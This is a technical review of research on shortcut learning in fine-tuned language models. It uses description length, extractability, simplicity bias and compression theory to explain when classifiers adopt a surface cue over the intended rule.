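| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 kilobits | 302 kilobits |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 kilobits | 515 kilobits |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 kilobits | 717 kilobits |

Description length, which reflects both the probe's accuracy and how difficult the tags are to extract, is shorter for the real tags than for the random ones in every layer. Accuracy alone suggests that layer 0 encodes the random tags better. In layer 1, the two accuracies differ by less than six points, but the description length is more than five times as long for the random tags.

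### Counting the cost in bits

Those description lengths come from prequential (or online) coding, the version of minimum description length (MDL) that Zhang and colleagues used on the RoBERTa models. A sender transmits the labels in portions, and a probe trained on all the labels sent so far predicts each new portion. Each yes-or-no label in the first portion takes one bit, because there is no probe yet. After that, a label takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability the probe gives to the correct label. That is 1 bit for a probability of 0.5 and about 0.01 bits for 0.99. The sender and receiver agree beforehand on the probe's design, random seed and training procedure, so they can train identical probes without sending the weights.

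Description length can separate two features even when their probes end up with the same accuracy. Suppose we label 800 sentences for whether they contain "the" and, separately, for whether their main verb is in the "-ing" form. For either feature, a probe trained on all 800 labels is 99% accurate on new sentences, but probes trained on fewer labels are more accurate for one feature than for the other.

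| Portion | Number of labels | "The": probability of correct label | "The": bits | "-ing" main verb: probability of correct label | "-ing" main verb: bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | no probe yet | 50 | no probe yet | 50 |
| 2 | 50 | 0.93 | 5 | 0.50 | 50 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.99 | 1 | 0.55 | 86 |
| 4 | 200 | 0.99 | 3 | 0.70 | 103 |
| 5 | 400 | 0.99 | 6 | 0.93 | 42 |
| Total | 800 | | 65 | | 331 |

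The probe needs little more than fifty sentences to learn to detect "the" but several hundred to detect the main verb, so the verb's labels take about five times as many bits to send. Sending the labels without any probe would take 800 bits. A very hard feature can take even more, because a probe that has learned the wrong pattern confidently gives some correct labels low probabilities. A correct label given a probability of only 0.1 takes 3.3 bits.

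Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which counts the bits needed to send the probe's weights directly, and reached the same conclusions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites Blier and Ollivier's finding that prequential coding gives much tighter estimates.

### Number sequences with an easy cue

Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis is that a classifier's use of the rule depends on two quantities. One is relative extractability,

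MDL(shortcut) / MDL(rule),

where each term is the description length of the feature in question. The ratio is above 1 if the rule's feature is easier to extract than the cue, and in the invented example it is 65/331, or about 0.2. The other quantity is the share of training examples that contain the cue without the rule's feature, and therefore count against the shortcut.

They first tested this on sequences of ten numbers, using an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) with no pretraining. The cue was always the presence of the number 2. The training set had 200,000 sequences. Half contained both the cue and the rule's feature, and half contained neither. Across runs, they replaced 0% to 50% of the sequences with counterexamples.

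| Rule: a sequence is positive if | Example | MDL of the rule's feature (kilobits) | MDL of the cue (kilobits) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it contains a 1 | 2 4 11 1 4 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 1.26 |
| it begins with a repeated number | 5 5 11 12 2 | 175.74 | 0.42 | 0.002 |
| it has a repeated number anywhere | 11 12 3 3 2 | 242.20 | 0.37 | 0.001 |
| its first and last numbers match | 7 2 11 12 7 | 397.64 | 0.37 | 0.001 |

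When the rule was to look for a 1, the network made no errors once 200 of the training sequences (0.1%) were counterexamples. It failed even with a large share of counterexamples when the rule was to compare the first and last numbers.

The contrast is clear, but it is close to a comparison of two points. Three of the ratios are nearly zero and none falls between 0.002 and 1.26, so the experiment cannot show whether the need for counterexamples falls gradually as the ratio rises. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that more features with a wider spread would help. The two longest descriptions also exceed the 200 kilobits needed to send the labels without a probe. The researchers attribute this to overfitting on the small early portions of the data, so these figures partly measure how confident the network's wrong predictions are when it has little data.

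### Twenty grammar datasets

In the main experiment, pretrained models classified English sentences as grammatical or ungrammatical. The rules concerned three areas of grammar: subject-verb agreement, words such as "ever" that need a negative context, and sentences such as "I know what you recognized", where the verb's object is missing from its usual place. Pairing these rules with cues such as sentence length, particular words, tense and singular nouns gave 20 datasets.

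In one dataset, the cue is a negation word. "No student who was wrong ever resigned" has the cue and is grammatical, while "The student who was wrong ever resigned" lacks it and is ungrammatical. Counterexamples such as "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" have the cue but are ungrammatical, because "not" is in the wrong place to make "ever" acceptable.

Each training set started with 2,000 sentences, and the share of counterexamples again ranged from 0% to 50%. For every dataset and model, the researchers averaged the classifier's F-score over all shares and parts of the test set. They then ranked the datasets by this score and by extractability, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A rank correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical. In the table, "n.s." marks correlations that are not statistically significant.

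| Model | Correlation with the rule's MDL alone | Correlation with the cue's MDL alone | Correlation with the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.72 | 0.65 | 0.79 |
| RoBERTa | −0.26 (n.s.) | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| GPT-2 | −0.56 | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| T5 | −0.91 | 0.04 (n.s.) | 0.57 |
| LSTM with GloVe word vectors | 0.12 (n.s.) | 0.44 (n.s.) | 0.14 (n.s.) |

Classifiers built on the four pretrained transformers did better on datasets where the rule's feature was easy to extract relative to the cue. When this relative ease was high, they used the rule even with no counterexamples in training. The network built on GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every context, learned only 11 of the 20 datasets. Most of those needed 50% counterexamples regardless of relative ease, so there was little variation to predict.

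The ratio is not always the best predictor. For T5, the extractability of the rule's feature alone does much better, and for RoBERTa the cue alone does almost as well as the ratio. The result for GPT-2 also depends on the scoring. When Lovering and colleagues instead ranked the datasets by the share of counterexamples a classifier needed for an F-score above 0.99, the correlations with the ratio were −0.79 for BERT, −0.71 for RoBERTa and −0.55 for T5, but GPT-2's was −0.29 and no longer significant. (They are negative because a higher ratio should mean that fewer counterexamples are necessary.)

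Probing accuracy, by contrast, did not predict the choice. The researchers left out pairs if a model could not reach 90% accuracy on both features separately, much like the exclusion rule in MSGS, but the result was the same when they put those pairs back. This partly resolves the original puzzle, since most evidence that BERT "knows" syntax consists of accuracies.

Extractability also depends on the model. One dataset contrasts true subject-verb agreement with agreement with the nearest noun. For BERT, the description lengths were 113 bits for the rule and 305 for the cue, a cue-to-rule ratio of 2.7. For GPT-2, they were 463 and 348, a ratio of 0.75. The same training data would therefore favour the rule in BERT and slightly favour the shortcut in GPT-2. When the cue was a particular word at the start of the sentence, it was far easier to extract than agreement in both models.

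The test behind all these figures contained no sentences with the rule's feature but without the cue, because such sentences are often impossible to write. For example, the word "ever" is acceptable only with something such as a negation, which is itself a possible cue. A classifier that answered "grammatical" only when it found both features would therefore have got a perfect score.

### The same relation in reinforcement learning

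Cruz, Pona and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features*, could test the missing combination. They fine-tuned GPT-2 by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes text and the training makes highly rewarded text more likely. The model had to continue a film review positively if its prompt had a certain feature and negatively if it did not. With *t*(*x*) = 1 for prompts that have the feature, the reward for continuing prompt *x* with text *y* was

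*R*(*x*, *y*) = *M*(*x* + *y*) if *t*(*x*) = 1, and −*M*(*x* + *y*) if *t*(*x*) = 0,

rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Here *M* is another model's score for how positive the whole text is. In one task, the prompt began with a rating out of ten, and the feature was a rating above six. The cue was the word "review" in front of the rating.

With no counterexamples, the average reward on prompts that separated the two features rose with the ratio of description lengths, as in ordinary fine-tuning. The model also needed more counterexamples for harder features before it did well on prompts with the cue alone. It needed 1% for a task about the words "film" and "movie", 5% for the rating task, and 50% for a task that depended on the number of spaces.

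Adding counterexamples also improved results for prompts with the rule's feature alone on the rating task, but not on most of the other tasks. Cruz and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to treat the three kinds of prompt it had seen as separate cases. A model can therefore learn that the cue is not enough without learning that it is irrelevant, a possibility that the grammar datasets leave open.

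A model can also earn a high reward on the counterexamples without learning the rule. When half of the training prompts have only the cue, a quarter have both features and a quarter have neither, a model that always writes negative text is right 75% of the time. On the task with spaces, GPT-2's reward for prompts with both features dropped sharply at high shares of counterexamples, which fits this strategy. The researchers discarded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so the published relation describes only runs that went reasonably well.

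### Passing a control task and still taking the shortcut

Differences in extractability could explain why models in MSGS pass the control tasks and then follow the surface cue. In the invented example, a classifier would easily pass the control task for the "-ing" feature, with a final accuracy of 99%. On ambiguous data, though, it would learn to use "the" within the first hundred or so sentences. After that it would get nearly everything right, so training would put little pressure on it to learn about verbs. Lovering and colleagues describe this as one feature hiding the other. They conclude that fine-tuning may not bring out a feature unless it is already easy enough to extract.

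The same reasoning could apply to HANS. In the number sequences, a 0.1% share of counterexamples was enough, but only when the rule's feature was as easy to extract as the cue. MNLI has an even smaller share of counterexamples to word overlap, and who did what to whom is surely harder to extract than the overlap. (The two cases differ in so many ways that this is only a rough guide.)

The results of Zhang and colleagues are harder to reconcile with this explanation, because description lengths for linguistic features mostly stopped shrinking long before the preference for linguistic rules appeared on MSGS. If relative extractability determines the choice, something else must have kept changing. Surface cues might have become harder to extract, for instance, but Zhang and colleagues did not probe for them. A good test would be to compute the description lengths of both features in every MSGS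 pair, using the same thirteen models.

### What the ratio measures

Lovering and colleagues state that they have not established a causal relation. Their measure of extractability is also a problem because it is itself a series of short fine-tuning runs. They computed description lengths "without freezing any parameters", whereas Voita and Titov freeze the pretrained model and train only the probe.

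The overlap is greater on the grammar datasets. To measure how easily the rule's feature is read out, the researchers trained the model to tell sentences with both features from sentences with the cue alone. A classifier has to learn the same distinction when its training set contains counterexamples. A model that is slow to learn it in the measurement will probably be slow to learn it in the experiment, whatever the reason, so some of the correlation comes from this shared task. This objection applies less to the results without counterexamples, but the published correlations average over all shares of counterexamples.

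The ratio can still be useful for prediction, but these points weaken the claim that it describes what pretraining has put into the representations. Its practical use is also limited, because a developer needs labelled examples that separate the two features to compute it, and could simply add those examples to the training data.

Lovering and colleagues argue that probing can measure a representation's inductive bias, because the easier a feature is to extract, the less evidence a model needs in fine-tuning to use it. Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2022) take up the same idea in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, responding to critics who pointed out that ordinary probing can give paradoxical results. Predicting which feature a model will choose requires measuring how easily both the linguistic feature and its competitor can be extracted.

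### Linear readability before fine-tuning

Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, avoid the circularity by taking their measurement from the frozen model. They created new facts from ones that language models had already learned. For example, they replaced each continent with a random animal, so that every European place was paired with "crab" and every Asian place with "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on some of these pairs without mentioning continents, then tested whether it gave the right animal for the remaining places, such as "crab" for Munich.

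Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well a linear probe could read the continent from the model's representation of each place. They deliberately kept the probe simple by compressing each representation to 16 numbers and letting the probe use only weighted sums of them. They scored it on places it had not been trained on and subtracted the score for always guessing the most common answer.

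Across 70 relations, the probe's score correlated with how well the new facts generalised, at between 0.87 and 0.92 in each of eleven models of 2 to 27 billion weights. Controlling for the model's ability to recall the original facts, the numbers of places and answers, and how often the places appear in pretraining text lowered the correlations to between 0.70 and 0.82. A model could recall two relations equally well but generalise from only one of them. The probe's top answers also tended to include the ones behind a fine-tuned model's mistakes. For example, when a model wrongly gave Munich the animal for Asia, Asia tended to be among the probe's top answers for Munich.

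The study provides correlational evidence that how easily a feature can be read out of the frozen model, and not just the speed of fine-tuning, predicts whether a classifier-like task will generalise. Every model learned its training examples perfectly, and the alternative to learning the general pattern was memorising each place separately. The study does not test a choice between a rule and a shortcut, because no surface cue competes with the continent.

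### Attempts to change the outcome

To test whether extractability causes a model to choose one feature over another, researchers would have to change a feature's extractability and see whether the choice changes too. Two papers propose ways to do this but do not try them. Lovering and colleagues suggest intermediate training, such as fine-tuning a model on parsing first, which might make syntactic features easier to extract. Cruz and colleagues mention selecting pretraining text to favour the desired features, or erasing unwanted ones from the representations.

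*measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* comes closer to such a test. It is an informal write-up of a project that relied partly on an automated research system from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The project trained Qwen3-1.7B on fully ambiguous pairs of features, drawn from a set of 37 that included language, tone, capital letters and false claims. In one pair, every training passage was either Spanish code or English prose. The resulting classifier sorted Spanish prose and English code by language.

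The study gives each feature a single strength score, like a chess rating, and predicts that a classifier will learn the stronger of two features. On pairs not used to fit the scores, this prediction was right 92.4% of the time for fine-tuned classifiers and 96.5% for linear probes on the frozen model. False claims, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest features, so a classifier meant to detect them could easily learn something else.

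For the probes, a short calculation explains what strength is. Suppose a passage's average representation is *m* ± *u* ± *v*, where *u* is the contribution of language and *v* that of code. The training classes then sit at *m* + *u* + *v* (Spanish code) and *m* − *u* − *v* (English prose), and a simple linear probe looks along the line between them, in the direction *u* + *v*. Spanish prose sits at *m* + *u* − *v*, and its score relative to the midpoint is

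(*u* + *v*) · (*u* − *v*) = |*u*|² − |*v*|².

If this is positive, the probe groups Spanish prose with Spanish code. The probe therefore classifies by whichever feature changes the representation more, which roughly matches the measurements.

Fine-tuned classifiers don't follow this calculation nearly as well. Their ranking of the 37 features correlated at only 0.63 with the probes' ranking. The two rankings differed most on features such as a single planted word, which barely affects the average representation but is easy for a fine-tuned model to find.

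Fine-tuned classifiers also responded more strongly than probes to two manipulations. When the prompt named the weaker feature as the one to classify by, the fine-tuned classifier usually moved towards it, while the representations of the passage and the probe's answers barely changed. Making the losing feature more intense, for example by turning every sentence into an outrageous lie, reversed 58% of the closest contests for fine-tuned classifiers, but only one of 663 for the probes.

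These results are evidence against the idea that linear readability in the frozen model fully determines what a fine-tuned classifier learns. They are compatible with Lovering and colleagues' hypothesis, because a description length measured by fine-tuning on the new prompts or passages might have changed along with the choice, but the study did not measure this. Its author estimates an 80% chance that the overall story is correct and thinks at least one of the conclusions is probably wrong.

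Strength also affected how much counterexamples helped. The study added all the passages from a third combination, such as Spanish prose, labelled them by the weaker feature, and tested the classifier on the fourth combination. This worked for 69% of pairs, but it regularly failed when the gap in strength was large. When the two features were about equally strong, around 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave nearly every passage the same label, and retraining on the same data sometimes changed which feature the classifier used.

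## Theories of when a learner takes the shortcut

Relative description length often predicts which feature a fine-tuned model will use, but it doesn't explain why training favours that feature. The usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn simple functions even when more complicated ones fit the data equally well. This bias can lead a network to learn a general pattern instead of memorising examples, but it is harmful when the simplest function is a shortcut.

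*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. If negative examples lie below zero on a number line and positive ones above it, a single threshold separates them. If the classes occupy five alternating bands, a classifier needs four thresholds. The paper describes networks trained on data with one coordinate of the easy kind and 49 of the banded kind, each of which predicted every label. The trained networks used only the easy coordinate. Shuffling its values between examples reduced performance to chance, while shuffling all the others made no difference. The networks still relied on the easy coordinate when it was less predictive than the banded ones.

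They found the same pattern in images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, where a zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. The networks classified by the digit and ignored the photograph. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the strongest spectral components of networks trained on this task do respond to the photograph. If so, these networks had learned something about the photograph without using it in their answers.

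Counting straight pieces works for artificial data, but nobody knows how many pieces a feature such as "main verb in the '-ing' form" would need. Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that earlier studies used partly artificial datasets because the field had no general definition of a feature. Other researchers have defined simple features as those that vary slowly across inputs, those that a small model can learn, or those that a linear probe can read out before training. Paren suggests in *Sometimes less is more* (2026) that these definitions will usually agree because they all reflect how much information it takes to describe a function.

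### Predictivity and availability

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two properties of a feature. Predictivity is how often the feature indicates the correct label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from its input and use it. Availability is close to what Lovering and colleagues call extractability.

Hermann and colleagues varied the two properties separately by generating data from two hidden numbers, a "core" feature and a shortcut. The sign of the core feature matched the label in 90% of examples. Each number set how far the input moved in its own random direction, and they made the shortcut more available by multiplying its movement. This scaling adds no information about the label, so a statistically ideal classifier would ignore the scaling. They measured a network's shortcut bias as its reliance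 on the shortcut minus the ideal classifier's reliance.

When both features were equally predictive, networks preferred the more available one. When the difference in availability was large enough, they preferred the shortcut even though it was less predictive. This happened, for example, when the shortcut was right 85% of the time and its scale was 64 times that of the core feature. Deeper networks were more biased toward the more available feature. Linear networks were nearly unbiased, but one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to create a bias.

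The researchers also derived a condition for very wide networks with one hidden layer of a common nonlinear type (ReLU). Such a network is more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature if

*a*ₛ*μ*ₛ > *a*꜀*μ*꜀,

where *a* is a feature's scale and *μ* increases with its predictivity. A predictivity of 90% corresponds to a *μ* of 1.28, and 85% to 1.04. By this formula, a shortcut that is right 85% of the time needs a scale only 1.24 times that of the core feature, while one that is right 60% of the time needs about five times the scale. The proof depends on several approximations, and the difference in sensitivity first appears in a ninth derivative. It is therefore better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

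None of this evidence comes from text. The main experiments used synthetic vectors. Others used drawings of a circle and a square, whose relative sizes determined their availability, and photographs of birds and faces. In the bird photographs, covering parts of the background or removing its colour made the classifier rely more on the bird. Text has no obvious equivalent of the area a feature covers in an image, so it is less clear how to change only the availability of a linguistic feature.

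*Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) reports a related result for text, using film reviews in which certain actors' names accompanied one sentiment. When 1% of the training data contained such a name, the classifier misclassified every test review in which the actor appeared with the opposite sentiment. Even 0.1% had a significant effect. This does not clearly show availability outweighing predictivity, however, because the classifier was only 77% accurate on sentiment when names appeared in 0.3% of the training data. A name may therefore have predicted sentiment more reliably than the classifier could from the rest of the review.

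### Choosing the shortest description

Predictivity and availability need a common unit before anyone can say how much of one outweighs the other. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, use bits. They treat a trained network as the solution to a compression problem. To transmit the labels of a dataset *D*, a sender first describes a model *p* and then uses its predictions to encode the labels. The total cost is

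*J*(*p*, *D*) = *L*(*p*) − Σ log₂ *p*(*y* | *x*),

where *L*(*p*) is the length of the model's description and the sum runs over the examples in *D*. A model that predicts well makes the labels cheap to send, but it may take more bits to describe. For *N* examples, the best model on average is the one that minimises

*L*(*p*) + *N* × *K*(*p*),

where *K*(*p*) is the average number of bits per label wasted because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones.

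The first term is fixed and the second grows with the data. With few examples, the account predicts that a network will use a short, imperfect shortcut. It should switch to a longer but more accurate rule when *N* exceeds

(*L*(rule) − *L*(shortcut)) / (*K*(shortcut) − *K*(rule)).

More data can also lead a network away from the intended rule. If a complicated cue predicts the training labels better than the rule does, a network should use the rule at moderate dataset sizes and switch to the cue at larger ones. The account therefore predicts that limiting the training data can sometimes make a classifier more robust.

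Marty and colleagues tested both predictions with small networks that judged whether a handwritten digit was below five. In one test, the digit's shape always gave the right label and its colour did so 75% of the time. In the other, shape was right only 85% of the time, but a watermark showed how to interpret the colour, and using it required memorising 100 patterns. As the training set grew, networks moved from relying on colour to relying on shape in the first test, and from shape to the watermark in the second.

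The researchers estimated each description length by training networks on data in which only one feature was informative. From these lengths they calculated the size at which the switch should happen, then compared it with the switch in networks trained on all the features. Across different noise levels and numbers of watermarks, the predicted and observed sizes correlated at 0.976. This strongly supports the theory, but only for small images and networks without pretraining. The observed switches were gradual, while the theory predicted sudden ones because each of its candidate models used a separate set of features, with no mixtures.

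### A worked example

The same reasoning applies to a training set with a few disambiguating examples. The figures below are an illustrative calculation and are not fitted to any experiment. Suppose a rule fits all *n* labels, while a shortcut gets a share *e* of them wrong. Besides its own description, the shortcut costs about *n* × *h*(*e*) bits, where

*h*(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂(1 − *e*)

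is the binary entropy. With 10 exceptions among 10,000 examples, each exception costs about 10 bits because the shortcut gives its label a probability of only 0.001. The other 9,990 labels cost 14 bits altogether, so the total is 114.

| Counterexamples among 10,000 | Cost of the shortcut's errors | Shorter total if the rule's description is 200 bits longer | Shorter total if it is 500 bits longer |
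|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 bits | shortcut | shortcut |
| 10 (0.1%) | 114 bits | shortcut | shortcut |
| 30 (0.3%) | 295 bits | rule | shortcut |
| 100 (1%) | 808 bits | rule | rule |

On fully ambiguous data, the shortcut and the rule both fit every example, so the theory predicts that the learner will adopt whichever has the shorter description. Collecting more ambiguous examples would not change the outcome.

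Memorising the exceptions would make little difference to the shortcut's description length, because specifying which 10 of the 10,000 examples are exceptions takes about 111 bits, almost the same number as getting them wrong adds. The calculation also implies that the number of counterexamples matters more than their share. Ten counterexamples add 81 bits in a training set of 1,000 and 147 bits in one of 100,000, although their share is a hundred times smaller in the larger set.

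A shortcut can become more competitive if a small amendment covers many of its exceptions. In MNLI, the word-overlap shortcut has 261 exceptions, which would take about 1,190 bits to encode. About half of them have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis. If no entailed example has that pattern, amending the shortcut to cover these cases would reduce the encoding to about 710 bits, plus the description of the amendment. To be preferred, the true rule would need a shorter total description than both the original and the amended shortcut.

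### Pretraining as a shorter description of the rule

The length of a description depends on the information the receiver already has. A network with random weights would need many examples to learn what a main verb is, while a pretrained one might need only to learn that the label depends on the main verb. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the description of a robust rule in this way, so a model can adopt the rule with less data. On this reading, inoculation takes fewer examples after more pretraining because the rule's description is shorter relative to the shortcut's, and RoBERTa-base would follow a rule without any counterexamples when the rule's description was shorter than the shortcut's.

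Some evidence for the general idea comes from Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned models by adjusting only *d* numbers, which a fixed random projection turned into changes to all the weights:

θ = θ₀ + *P*(θ*ᵈ*).

Here θ₀ is the pretrained weights, θ*ᵈ* is the list of *d* adjustable numbers and *P* is the projection. They looked for the smallest *d* that reached 90% of the performance of ordinary fine-tuning, and interpreted it as the length of the task's description given what the model had learned in pretraining. For a paraphrase task with about 3,700 training examples, this *d* was 1,608 for BERT-base, 896 for RoBERTa-base and 207 for RoBERTa-large. They also pretrained a RoBERTa-base model themselves and measured *d* every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily on six datasets, including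 MNLI.

These measurements don't distinguish rules from shortcuts. A classifier can reach 90% of normal MNLI performance while using word overlap, so the measurements may be falling partly because the shortcut is becoming easier to describe. If pretraining shortened the descriptions of the rule and the shortcut equally, the classifier's preference between them would not change. The results of Zhang and colleagues are also as hard to reconcile with this explanation as with relative extractability, because the description lengths they measured stopped shrinking too early.

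To test this interpretation, researchers could, before running the inoculation experiments, estimate both description lengths at several amounts of pretraining and calculate how many counterexamples each model should need. They could also vary the size of the training set, since the account predicts how the turning point should move. If the turning point changed while the difference in length stayed the same, the interpretation would be wrong. The extra training on parsing that Lovering and colleagues suggest would provide a more convincing test if it shortened only the rule's description, because the number of counterexamples needed should then fall by a predictable amount.

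### Masked words and word-level cues

*On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (Chiang, 2021) gives a more specific reason why pretraining might help. If a masked word is a misleading cue, the model learns to predict it from its context, and a classifier can then use this prediction as an alternative to the cue itself.

The argument makes three assumptions about a text *X* and its label *Y*:

- It is possible to extract two features from the text, *X*₁ (the cue, such as the presence of a certain word) and *X*₂ (the context).
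- The cue predicts the label well but not perfectly.
- The context determines the label completely.

Let Π be the probability of each value of the cue given the context, *P*(*X*₁ | *X*₂), and suppose the model estimates it perfectly. Once Π is known, the context contains no further information about the cue. Since the context determines the label, the label contains none either. Any information the cue has about the label must therefore also be present in Π, or in symbols

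*I*(Π; *Y*) ≥ *I*(*X*₁; *Y*),

where *I* is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. Chiang also proves that some learning method can learn to classify from Π about as fast as a classifier can learn from the cue. A network with a simplicity bias then has an easy feature available that depends on the context.

The proof doesn't establish that a real network will use Π. Practitioners fine-tune on unmasked text and don't give the classifier these probabilities. Chiang also notes that the model's prediction of some other word may rely on the cue and be even more informative than Π.

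Chiang tested the idea on hate-speech detection, where classifiers can learn to treat harmless mentions of groups, such as "woman" or "gay", as a sign of hate. Chiang pretrained networks on the task's own training texts with different masking policies. The table shows how often the classifiers flagged harmless texts that mentioned a group.

| Pretraining | False positives |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
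| Ordinary random masking | 25.1% |
| Slightly less masking, chosen at random | 25.7% |
| The same reduction, but group mentions never masked | 32.5% |

The last two policies masked the same expected number of words, so the difference of about 7 points comes from whether the model had to predict group mentions, which supports the proposed mechanism. But pretraining without ever masking group mentions still removed about 14 points of the original error, so most of the benefit came from something else. On a second task, name recognition, the proposed mechanism accounted for an even smaller part of the improvement.

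The theorem is less useful for fully ambiguous data, because the cue predicts every label and Π can at best be equally informative. A model pretrained on general text may also estimate the wrong probabilities. In ordinary English, an "-ing" main verb barely changes the probability that the sentence contains "the", even if the two always occur together in a small labelled dataset. Chiang avoided this problem by pretraining the networks on the labelled dataset's own texts. The argument also does not cover cues that no single masked word contains, such as sentence length.

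### Parity rules and differences between architectures

Researchers use parity tasks to test these theories on rules that are short to state but hard to learn. The parity of a string of bits is whether it contains an odd or even number of 1s. In Paren's version, only half of the bits count toward the parity, and the network must learn which ones. Longer strings make the parity feature less available, and flipping some of the labels makes it less predictive.

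One experiment combined five weak features, each right 60% of the time, with a strong one that was always right. An ideal compressor would use the strong feature because it allows a much shorter description of the labels. If the feature is the parity of five bits in a 10-bit string, there are 252 ways to choose those bits, so 8 bits are enough to specify them, given that the rule is a parity. If the weak features make independent errors, encoding the labels with them alone would take at least 0.85 bits per label, or 6,800 bits for 8,000 examples. Yet a transformer and a simple feed-forward network both fitted 8,000 training examples almost perfectly while struggling to use the strong feature when its string had 10 bits or more. They could use it with longer strings only when the weak features had just two bits each.

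Under the compression account, enough data should eventually favor parity even if it takes a long description in the network's own terms, because the length of that description is fixed. When Paren supplied new examples at every step, the feed-forward network improved, as the account predicts, but the transformer often got worse despite 100,000 training steps.

The transformer's problem seems to be slow optimisation. On a single 18-bit parity with a limit of 10,000 steps, it reached 76% test accuracy with 8,000 training examples but only 50% with 80,000, when it could not fit even the training data. With ten times as many steps, its test accuracy on the larger training set rose to 100%. The compression account assumes that training finds the shortest total description and does not account for the time this takes. In an easier experiment with two features, both networks learned to use the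 better one with at least 80,000 examples.

Overall, the transformer did better with noisy labels and the feed-forward network with long parities. But the transformer had about 35 times as many weights and a different learning rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. Kharitonov and Chaabouni provide better evidence that simplicity depends on the architecture. They trained networks on one example, in which 40 copies of one symbol became 40 copies of another. All 100 runs of a recurrent network without attention learned to match the length of the input, while nearly all the convolutional networks and transformers learned to output 40 symbols whatever the input. The measured description lengths followed the same pattern. Matching the length had a much shorter description for the recurrent network, and a constant output had a much shorter one for the other two.

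Transformers are biased towards functions with low sensitivity, whose output seldom changes when one input bit changes. Parity is the opposite extreme, because changing any bit included in the parity changes the answer. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely fails to compute parity on sufficiently long strings. The proof covers random weights and long inputs, so it doesn't rule out learning parities of moderate length.

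This bias can also make a transformer learn the wrong rule when its training inputs contain errors. Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, trained networks on strings with randomly flipped bits and tested them on clean ones. Transformers learned some parity and majority rules that recurrent networks could not, but they usually failed on randomly chosen functions of a few bits. Even when they failed on clean strings, they were nearly optimal on noisy ones, because noise can make a simpler function the best predictor. A held-out test with the same noise would therefore not reveal the error.

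### Variation between runs and checkpoints

Under the compression account, the network design, starting weights and dataset determine which pattern a model learns. Yet BERT's accuracy on HANS varied widely between fine-tuning runs that started from the same pretrained weights. The theory could be made probabilistic by assuming that each extra bit in a pattern's total halves the chance that the model learns it. A difference of 10 bits would then give odds of about 1,000 to 1, so runs should disagree only when the two patterns' totals are nearly equal. This could explain why scores vary much more on some tasks than on others, but nobody has checked whether the totals are nearly equal on the more variable tasks.

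Reversals between checkpoints are harder for this theory to explain. If pretraining steadily shortened the rule's description, a model should switch from the shortcut to the rule permanently. OLMo3-32B instead switched from arithmetic to counting and back. Small fluctuations in two nearly equal description lengths could produce such reversals, but the theory doesn't explain why the lengths would stay so close for so long. Aghajanyan and colleagues measured the steady decline for whole tasks, so it could hide fluctuations in the balance between two features.

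### Measuring description length in a real model

The theoretical quantity behind *L*(*p*) is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the model, and no general procedure can compute it. Marty and colleagues estimate it from prequential coding, by adding up the extra bits a network spends on each label before it has finished learning:

*L*(*p*) ≈ Σ (log₂ *p*_final(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*) − log₂ *pᵢ*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)),

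where *pᵢ* is the network trained on the examples before the *i*th. By this measure, a simple feature is one that a network learns from few examples. The claim that networks prefer simple features then comes close to saying that they prefer the features they learn quickly. It still has content, because the researchers measure each feature separately and then predict what happens when the features compete.

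The estimate depends on the order of the data, the learning rate and every other detail of training. It also requires training networks to convergence at many dataset sizes, which is why Marty and colleagues used such small networks. Repeating the procedure for each feature and checkpoint of a model with billions of weights would take far more computation. With natural text, it is also difficult to create data in which only one feature is informative.

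Researchers also disagree about how to combine the two lengths. Lovering and colleagues use their ratio, while the compression account uses their difference. A cue of 65 bits and a rule of 331 have the same ratio as a cue of 650 bits and a rule of 3,310. But on 10,000 examples, the compression account predicts that a learner will choose the rule after about 27 counterexamples in the first case and about 450 in the second. An experiment that varied the two lengths while keeping their ratio fixed could show which calculation predicts a real classifier's choice.
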